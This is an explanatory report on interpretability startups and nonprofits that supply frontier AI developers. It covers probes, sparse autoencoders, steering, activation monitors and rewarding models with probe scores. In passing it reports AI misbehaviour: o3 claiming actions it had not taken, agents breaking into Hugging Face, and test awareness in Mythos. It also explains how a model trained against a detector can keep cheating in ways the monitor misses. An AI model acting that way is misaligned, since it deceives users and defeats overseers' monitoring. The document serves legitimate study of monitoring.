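# Interpretability startups and nonprofits as suppliers to frontier AI developers

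## What outside interpretability suppliers do and why they need developers' permission

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models and employ their own interpretability researchers. Since 2024, a few outside organisations have also offered interpretability tools or staff who use them. They include Goodfire, a venture-funded company in San Francisco, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 to work on models and systems inside the company.

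What a supplier can do depends first on who holds a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model. When the model processes an input, it combines the input with the weights, layer by layer, and produces intermediate numbers called activations. Most interpretability tools work on activations, which nobody can compute without the weights. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama 3.1 models, and a supplier with enough hardware can run these open-weight models and record their activations without asking anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface (an API), which takes in a request and returns the model's output. To look inside one of these closed models, a supplier needs the developer to hand over the weights, run the supplier's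 code on the developer's machines, or let the supplier's staff in, and the developer sets the terms in each case.

The terms for these degrees of access come from auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, an outsider can only query a system and observe the output. White-box access extends to the system's weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in a weight or an input would change the output). Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal evaluations. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it a little further). They conclude that interpreting an audit's results properly requires knowing what access the auditor had.

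Two years later, little had changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said that outside access to frontier systems was often restricted to the API and subject to the developer's discretion, and that access to model internals was "highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), published the same month, proposed three levels of access. It suggested the highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

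Developers have a reason to withhold model weights, because anyone who obtains them has the whole product and can remove its safeguards and run it unsupervised. That seems to me a much stronger argument for supervising access than for refusing it.

 Casper and colleagues likewise looked for ways to perform white-box audits with minimal security risk.

### How the methods work

Both suppliers draw on mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as aiming to understand the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities. Researchers study the activations of neurons, the network's basic units. They can collect the inputs that give a neuron a high activation and look for what those inputs have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* retold the familiar example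 of a neuron in an image-recognition model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposed in October 2026 that the neuron detects pointy objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata then turned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of them. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may do something different in combination with others. OpenAI published GPT-2 XL's weights in 2019, so Cammarata could do this work at another company without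 OpenAI's permission.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which a model has three neurons and researchers average their activations over texts about cats in various contexts. If the average is (0.8, 0, 0.35), that vector gives a direction, d. For a new input with activations a, the probe measures how closely a points along d, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them, a·d / (‖a‖‖d‖). Activations of (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) score 0.97, a strong sign of cats, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores only 0.04. Real probes work the same way in thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples with and without the property. A probe can miss cases its examples don't cover, so one built on texts about cats as pets may miss cats in biology. Anthropic used a probe on its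 model Claude Mythos Preview to check for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, and found them between 8% and 17% of the time.

Single neurons often lack a tidy meaning because a network can use them in combination. In the blog's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It turns the activations a into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list as â. In its standard form, training minimises

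‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. People, or another AI model, then examine the inputs that switch a feature on and give it a label. In an artificially simple model of 512 neurons, one feature seemed to mean "God". Researchers who looked more closely at features of this kind found them much vaguer: a "God" feature might come on for any awe-inspiring passage, or for text with no logical connection to religion. A label is a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

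Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces an activation a at some layer with a + αd, where the vector d represents a concept. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Anthropic used a negative α to suppress test awareness in Mythos, to see how the model would then behave.

In transcript analysis, the analyst searches and classifies records of what a model said and did, which requires no activations. Another language model usually does most of the reading because there is so much text. Transluce points out that the record of a single agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word fragments. Transluce's tool Docent searches these records for problems such as corrupted test tasks, which an agent may fail for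 reasons unrelated to its ability.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Does an ordinary API suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | The weights, or a developer who records activations on request | No |
| Probe | Activations, plus labelled examples | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a very large number of inputs | No |
| Steering | The means to alter activations during a run | No |
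| Transcript analysis | Records of outputs and actions | Yes for released models; the developer holds records of training and internal use |

Even the method in the last row, which never touches the weights, sometimes needs the developer's permission. An outsider can question a released model through the API and analyse the answers, but records of how an unreleased model behaves, or how agents behave inside the developer's own systems, exist only on the developer's servers.

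### Goodfire and Transluce

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded Goodfire in 2024 and announced a $7 million seed round that August. Ho, the chief executive, had previously founded the recruiting company RippleMatch, where Balsam was the founding engineer. McGrath, the chief scientist, came from DeepMind, where he had founded the mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic later became a shareholder. In its first announcement, Goodfire said that its purpose was "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" and that it aimed to mitigate catastrophic risks.

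Goodfire has since put more emphasis on building AI in how it describes its work. Its 2025 *About Us* page gave its mission as to understand and "thoughtfully design superintelligent AI", and by May 2026 it wanted to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI". Its products changed in the same way. In April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presented its platform, Ember, as direct, programmable access to a model's internals, and said that the company would pursue research with frontier developers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* calls the 2026 version a "model design environment". It is meant to let customers gain insight into a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in production. The company names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners.

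Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the page for its product Silico, invites enquiries from anyone training or fine-tuning a model. Selling to these customers addresses the problem of permission, because the customer paying for the work already has the weights, can grant access to them, and wants Goodfire to examine them.

Transluce, a nonprofit that Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched in October 2024, started from nearly the opposite position. According to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*, Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI. Schwettmann came from research at MIT. In their founding letter, they wrote that "Companies building AI systems cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because of the conflict with commercial priorities. Their stated mission was to build open, scalable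 technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest.

In the letter, Transluce also said it would first release its tools as open source and apply them publicly to open-weight models, so that outsiders could check and improve the analyses. Once the tools had passed that scrutiny, it would work with frontier developers and governments to bring their internal assessments up to the public standard. This order makes sense given the constraint on weights. Few people can repeat an analysis done inside OpenAI, so it is better to establish a tool's reputation first on models like Llama, where anyone can repeat the analysis and find mistakes.

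The second stage came quickly. Claude 4 appeared in May 2025, seven months after the launch, and Transluce says Docent was used in that model's pre-deployment safety analysis. It also says more than 25 organisations use Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transluce has also leaned towards methods that do not require weights. *AI Behavior Engineer*, one of its recent job advertisements, describes it as specialising in behavioural evaluations of frontier systems, which can start from a released model's API. Goodfire has no such fallback with a closed model because its main products read and alter internals.

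### Neighbouring organisations, and how evaluators differ

Decode Research maintains Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring model internals, and SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders. It asks for donations to support both. In 2025 it worked with participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme on a public version of Anthropic's circuit tracing, a method that produces a graph of some of the internal steps behind an output. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the resulting library works on popular open-weight models, so outsiders can use the method without access to Claude's weights, which stayed at Anthropic.

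The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also supplies open models together with their training data, which outside researchers otherwise lack. Goodfire used this material to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. According to Ai2, the researchers found that the training had made its Olmo model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Nobody would have thought to test for this behaviour. Because the individual pairs were public, the researchers could trace changes in behaviour back to the data points that caused them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

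A supplier provides tools or skilled labour, which the customer may use to examine a model, repair it or make it more capable. An evaluator instead produces a judgement that other people can rely on. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or provide additional evidence on them. The standard example of an evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members helped to investigate and publish what had happened. METR asks for wide access to do this work, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"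 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The November 2026 agreements cover both kinds of work, though OpenAI called Goodfire, Transluce, METR and Apollo Research (another evaluator) all independent assessors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use them to improve safety, while METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looked "a lot like" contract work. Transluce does both kinds of work, since it supplies Docent to developers and is also to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. An organisation that does both would be reviewing its own work if it ever had to judge a system that it helped to build or repair.

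### What would count as influence

The claim that suppliers give outsiders influence over frontier developers can mean any of four things: a tool is available, a developer uses it, a decision changes as a result, or the outsider is free to say publicly what it found. A product page or code repository shows that a tool is available, and a developer's published safety report can show that the developer used it, but these sources give little evidence of whether the tool changed a decision.

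An outside supplier influences a developer's practice when a training, release or safeguard decision would have been different without the supplier's work. For example, a developer might postpone a release because a supplier's probe exposed a fault that its own tests had missed. Running the probe, noting the result and releasing the model on the planned day would count only as use. Distinguishing influence from use requires some knowledge of what the developer would otherwise have done, which usually only the developer has. Docent's part in the Claude 4 analysis is evidence of use. Transluce also says that developers have used its systems to align models like Claude 4, which suggests something stronger, but it doesn't name any decision that changed as a result.

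A supplier can be free to publish its findings without influencing the developer, or the reverse. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and reported publicly that o3 tended to claim it had taken actions for users when it had not. The report does not by itself show that OpenAI changed anything. Under the new agreement, OpenAI has given Transluce access to some unreleased models, but Mowshowitz notes that Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. If one of those results led OpenAI to retrain a model, people outside the two organisations might never hear of it.

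## Goodfire's tools for reading and monitoring models, and how well they test

Goodfire started with sparse autoencoders, and its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an early trial on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers tried many training settings and datasets, and got the most useful features for chat applications from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. An automated process wrote a readable label for each feature. To find which features affected an answer, the researchers used gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature were slightly stronger or weaker. They could then strengthen or weaken a feature while trying to limit damage to the model's general performance.

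Goodfire launched its platform, Ember, on 23 December 2024, and on 10 January 2025 it announced open-source autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Outsiders can therefore run their own text through the models and autoencoders to see whether a feature's label fits. In a safety statement published the same day as Ember, Goodfire suggested using feature control for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), as it had already done with the testing company Haize Labs.

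When Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) described Ember as a "universal, model-agnostic platform", but that is true at most of the procedure. An autoencoder learns from one model's activations, and its features and labels don't carry over to another model, so Goodfire has to collect activations and train a new autoencoder for each model a customer brings. In the same announcement, Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. Hsu knows Evo 2 well enough to judge, but he was speaking as Goodfire's partner on the day of its fundraising.

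Goodfire's current platform, Silico, relies less on any one method. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, predicts that no single tool will prevail. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Balsam expects each of these three to need a different tool. For the residual stream, he favours a newer method that represents a concept with several dimensions together, which avoids some of the faults of sparse autoencoders. In a vision model, for example, it represents a rabbit with a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. He thinks the MLP neurons are already fairly tractable, and that attention will need a method that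 breaks up the model's parameters.

### From activations to a blocked request

One of Goodfire's customers, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, wanted to stop private data from being passed on. Its case shows the steps.

First, software splits a message into tokens. The model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer, and at a chosen layer Goodfire's code copies it. Call the copy a. To turn it into features, the autoencoder's first half (the encoder) computes

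f = max(0, Wa + b)

Each row of the matrix W is a direction, so Wa measures how far the activations point along each of many thousands of directions. The encoder sets negative results to zero, which leaves only a few active features. A tool such as Ember can show the labels of these features to a user, who can then strengthen or weaken a feature.

A monitor needs a single score instead. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual baseline, a logistic regression on one layer's activations:

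p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + c))

Training adjusts w and c so that labelled examples of private data score close to 1 and everything else scores close to 0. If w·a + c is 2 for a token, p is 0.88, so a system would flag that token at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more private data but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it decides whether missed data or false alarms matter more.

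Rakuten's detector scores each token, according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two Goodfire employees. So the system can pick out a name or telephone number before it sends a message on. To judge a whole request, an operator has to combine the token scores, for instance by taking the highest or the average. The operator must also decide whether to refuse a flagged request, log it, or pass it to a person or a larger model. Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, and Goodfire has begun to use probe scores as a reward in training.

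Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. They use activations that the model already computes to answer, so they add only a small calculation. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the bill if that model is about as capable as the first.

It is doubtful that the autoencoder helps a monitor. For the Rakuten work, Goodfire trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using text in several languages, and then froze it. It trained some probes on the resulting features and others directly on the activations. According to the podcast notes, classifiers on raw activations sometimes beat those on autoencoder features at detecting private data, hallucinations and harmful intent. Outside Goodfire, Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that attempts to use the maps for practical tasks, such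 as lie detection, generally failed to outperform simpler methods. Because Goodfire's own staff and its research competitors agree, this is one of the better-supported findings about the tools, and it counts against Ember's original design. An autoencoder still has the advantage of giving a person something to read beyond a score.

Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, discuss another way to improve a plain probe, called "prompted probing". The operator first gives the model a description of what to look for, then applies a probe to the resulting activations. This takes some extra computation on every check, whereas an autoencoder takes most of its computation during training.

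### Reading a trillion-parameter model

Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models. In February 2026, Goodfire reported an attempt to interpret Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire's engineers collected the model's activations and trained a sparse autoencoder on them.

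The difficulty was mostly the volume of data. Tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful autoencoder for a small model, but a large model represents more concepts and finer distinctions, and Goodfire judged that Kimi K2 would need billions. Goodfire used 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia, and recorded activations from a single layer. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken almost a year.

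Companies that serve large models to the public reach much higher speeds with inference servers, programs that split a model across several chips and process many requests together. Goodfire modified an open-source one called SGLang. The techniques that make such a program fast also mix up the data that interpretability researchers want. SGLang joins text from unrelated requests into one long sequence, cuts long documents into chunks that it processes separately, and divides the calculation among eight chips. Simply copying the data as it passed through would produce billions of vectors with no record of which word each one belonged to.

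Goodfire avoided part of the problem by feeding the model only existing text, whose tokens a model can process in parallel, instead of having it write new text one token at a time. Goodfire also took its copies at a point in the layer where the eight chips had just merged their results, so every copy was complete. The modified program first put each copy in spare memory on the chip, which is quick and lets the model keep running. A second process moved the copies to the computer's main memory. A third sorted them by document, marked each vector with its position in the text and wrote it to disk.

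This gave 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight chips. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours, or six hours on ten machines. Goodfire thought a simpler approach on the same hardware would need closer to a week. Its engineers then used the autoencoder to steer Kimi K2 as it reasoned, turning features up and down partway through the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. They observed that prompting a model generally changes the answer but not the underlying reasoning.

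A model's size therefore doesn't prevent a company from reading its activations, if the company can afford the machines. Goodfire reports measurements of speed and storage, but only examples of the features and a demonstration of the steering. These don't show how often a feature's label is wrong or how much the steering harmed Kimi K2's coding. An outsider could find out because Moonshot published the weights, though doing the job in six hours would take 80 chips.

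### The Baseten monitor and the problem of false alarms

In October 2026 Goodfire released a monitor for models hosted on Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses. A host that runs open-weight models needs no permission from the companies that trained them. On Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model, the monitor reportedly caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones. Monitoring 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for a language model that reads every step.

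What these rates mean in practice depends on how many sessions are bad to begin with. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 sessions and 1% of them are bad. There are then 100 bad sessions, of which the monitor catches 94, and 9,900 safe ones, of which it wrongly flags about 861. Somebody who works through the 955 flags will find that about one in ten is right. In general, if a share q of sessions is bad, the share of flags that are right is

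0.94q / (0.94q + 0.087(1 − q))

and it falls quickly as bad sessions become rarer.

| Share of 10,000 sessions that are bad | Bad sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 of 1,000 | 783 of 9,000 | 55% |
| 1% | 94 of 100 | 861 of 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 869 of 9,990 | 1% |

If half of the sessions in a test were bad, 92% of flags would be correct, so a balanced test can make a monitor look much better than it will in use. For half of the flags to be correct when 1% of sessions are bad, Goodfire would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to about 0.95% without catching fewer bad sessions.

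Blocking every flagged session would interrupt roughly one safe session in eleven, which most customers would not accept. The monitor looks much more useful as a first filter. If the reported prices hold at larger volumes, running it on 10,000 sessions would cost $340, and having a language model read only the 955 flagged sessions would add about $148. Having the language model read all 10,000 would cost about $1,550, over three times as much. The language model would not see the six bad sessions that the monitor missed, so those would still get through.

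Before relying on the 94%, a buyer would want to know what counted as a bad session and who decided. Crude attacks staged for a test are easier to catch than misuse by a patient attacker, and the figure would be inflated if Goodfire tuned the threshold on the same sessions it then scored. Accuracy also depends on the type of misuse. Harmful cybersecurity requests, for example, can look very much like ordinary coding requests, so a monitor for them tends either to miss attacks or to flag legitimate programming.

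The comparison with a language model also covers only cost. Josh Engels, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks people who need to classify something should usually use a language model instead of a probe. His first exception is efficiency, since a probe on the model's own activations is extremely cheap and fast. Goodfire's reported saving fits that exception, but a buyer can't weigh it without knowing how many bad sessions the language model would have caught and how many safe ones it would have flagged. The figures are best treated as a supplier's claim until someone outside Goodfire and Baseten repeats the test.

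### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable

A monitor can work without anyone understanding the model, because it needs only a signal that tends to accompany bad behaviour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata makes the more ambitious claim that people can understand most of a network one neuron at a time.

If Cammarata is right, the original argument for sparse autoencoders was mistaken. Researchers designed them to undo superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which they blamed for polysemanticity (neurons that seem to have several meanings). Cammarata helped to spread this view and now rejects it. He thinks most of the apparent mixing of meanings comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends it to related ones as training continues. One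 neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was a random mixture.

Some of his examples are persuasive. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded strings in web addresses and on some Bengali text. He decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and both results contained "pr".

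Cammarata reports a higher figure for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open-weight model, than the 70% he reports for GPT-2 XL. According to his preliminary audits, about 90% of Qwen3-32B's "neuron poles" have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one of the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron's activation can move.

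The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023, as Zvi Mowshowitz says on his blog, thezvi. The two figures therefore don't show a rise to 90% in three years. Even on GPT-2 XL, whose neurons are the same as in 2023, Cammarata now has much better AI models to help him, whereas his early automated tools could label only a small slice of the network. He also counts more loosely, since a neuron can have "one main meaning" and several offshoots. Sample size matters least, because with 500 neurons drawn at random, chance alone would move the 70% by about four points either way.

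The Qwen3-32B figure also differs in the model and the unit. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to French text and its negative pole to sport. Counting by poles gives two clean results for what is one neuron with two unrelated meanings. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those neurons could still have two different meanings.

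Much depends on who decides that a set of examples shares one meaning. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and wrote enthusiastically about Cammarata's essay on his blog Hyperdimensional, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. He uses the example to illustrate how a network might sort the world differently from people. It can also be read as a warning, because someone clever and determined can find something in common among the items in almost any list. The way to tell a discovery from a rationalisation is to write the description down first, then have someone else use it to predict when the neuron will fire on new text. The test should include weak activations, since an explanation that fits only the strongest ones may leave out part of what the neuron does. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and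 its technical companion paper had not appeared when the essay drew its first reactions.

Neel Nanda objects to both the definition and the conclusion. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also objected that partial explanations do not guarantee a complete picture, which would be true even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and larger groups add many more combinations.

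Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. As in a crossword, each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones can be, so he thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out the parts that matter for safety. "Deception", for instance, may consist of smaller mechanisms that nobody would recognise without understanding the rest of the network. This is a reasonable research programme, but it depends on explaining most of the network. Until that is done, Nanda's objection stands, and it is more serious for certifying that a model is safe than for catching some of its misbehaviour.

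People at OpenAI received the essay most warmly, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Specialists were less enthusiastic. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz saw OpenAI staff from outside interpretability call it a breakthrough, while interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, said it was fine. Ball himself cautioned that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

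None of these reactions is a check of the numbers. The closest is *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a LessWrong post whose author had independently explored GPT-2 XL's neurons. The post compares a neuron to the English word "gate", which might seem to have two meanings to someone whose language has separate words for a pedestrian gate and a vehicle gate. This supports Cammarata's view of neurons, but the exploration was informal and did not recount his 500. The weights of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are both public, so an outside team could draw its own random sample and score it by a rule fixed in advance. The team would need Cammarata's exact rule for "one main meaning" to tell whether it had reproduced his result.

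## Training models with interpretability signals: Goodfire's experiments and the objection

Goodfire also wants to use what it finds inside a model to change how the model learns. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, called this "intentional design" in July 2025 in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the full idea in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

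McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. A developer trains a model, tests it, adjusts the data or the reward, trains again, and hopes the tests catch everything that matters. Under intentional design, the developer would look at what the model would learn from each training example and choose which parts to keep.

His toy example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To see this coming, Goodfire takes the gradient g, which shows how the example pushes on the model's activations, and compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a feature has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ at some token, its part in the lesson is roughly

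fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

averaged over all the tokens in the text. The features that score highly include maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with either. A person, or a language model working from written principles, could then keep the maths and reject the rest.

McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails to stop a model from learning pirate speech, because the data still favours it and the model learns to represent it another way. He calls his guiding principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. He says other algorithms work, though so far mostly on simple behaviours and small circuits. The meaning of a feature can also drift during training, so an initially correct label may become wrong.

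A developer can also act before training begins. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, in its study of Olmo's training data, predicted how preference training would change the model and tested targeted fixes. A developer who repairs the data this way never rewards the model for scoring well on a detector, the practice critics object to.

### Rewarding a model with probe scores

Goodfire's main published example rewards a model based on a detector's score. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They took their questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

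To get labels, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and search the web to mark each one as supported or hallucinated. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's labels. One probe finds where a claim starts and stops, and a hallucination probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false. On held-out data, the hallucination probe reached an AUC of 0.94, meaning it would score a random false claim higher than a random true one 94% of the time.

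When the hallucination probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Two repair probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether the response has dealt with the error. One grades retractions and the other grades corrections. The reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × repair probe's score

where the original Gemma judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. Because the three multiply, a response that scores well on the probe but reads as nonsense earns very little.

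Reinforcement learning then adjusted Gemma's weights over 360 steps to make well-rewarded repairs more likely. Throughout training, the repair probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed each repair, not from the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations alone.

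Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps at about $3,818, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. The probes also extracted information that Gemma couldn't express in text. When the researchers used the probes to choose among 256 candidate repairs from the untrained model, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own repairs.

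The headline result, a 58% fall in hallucinations compared with the original Gemma, comes from the whole system. The monitor runs alongside the trained model, which writes 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim. The best one goes into the answer before the model continues writing.

| What is running | Fall in hallucinations compared with the original Gemma |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
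| Trained model with monitor, repairs kept out of the answer | 31% |
| Untrained model with monitor, repairs inserted in the answer | Roughly 31% |
| Trained model with monitor, best of 32 repairs inserted in the answer | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 come from changes in the model's own behavior and 13 from repairs that directly resolve an error. The other 35 come from the effect of inserted repairs on later text, since a model makes fewer false claims after it has just corrected itself. Gemma without this training also gets much of that benefit. Goodfire said in its February 2026 funding announcement that it had halved a model's hallucinations with "interpretability-informed training", but without the monitor the training cut them by only a tenth.

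In use, the monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of its flags were wrong. Of the hallucinations it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so roughly a third of all the model's hallucinations were caught and then corrected or retracted.

The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on the other benchmarks changed by about a point or less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Occasionally, repeated repairs within one answer made the text incoherent.

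Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers, with much the same prompts and tools, which is a weakness of the design. If Gemini is wrong about something, the probes learn the mistake and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked labels by hand to limit this, but an evaluation with a different grader would be more convincing.

### Why critics object to training on a detector

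Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a probe catches 90 of the cheats. The developer penalises the model whenever the probe fires, and after training the probe fires on only five tasks. The model may have almost stopped cheating, or it may cheat as often as before in a form that the probe mostly misses. The developer can no longer use the probe to find out which is true, and may be worse off than before, with a model that still cheats and a probe that rarely detects it.

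On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, training models with interpretability signals is known as "The Most Forbidden Technique". Commenters on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* debated whether Goodfire was doing something different. One thought it might be, because choosing among the components of a gradient differs from punishing a model for bad thoughts. Another replied that this would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every component, since the training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they didn't understand. A third pointed to human compassion, which seems to work through an internal reward that depends on what we believe about other people, and doesn't wear off with age. That commenter thought some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be good and others terrible, but that researchers still lacked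 the theory to tell them apart.

This kind of training also creates a problem for people outside the company doing it. In a discussion on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* about whether Goodfire's funding was a big deal, one critic expected it to make interpretability harder overall. The critic defended the guess-and-check loop that McGrath wants to replace as one of the main assurances that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good. Outside assessors who read activations rely on that assurance, so they would need to know which signals the developer had used in training.

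### Goodfire's reply and the controlled studies

McGrath accepts that the naive version, backpropagating through a probe, fails because the model learns to fool it. But he writes that fairly simple changes, such as running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, have held up through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. He also reports being surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

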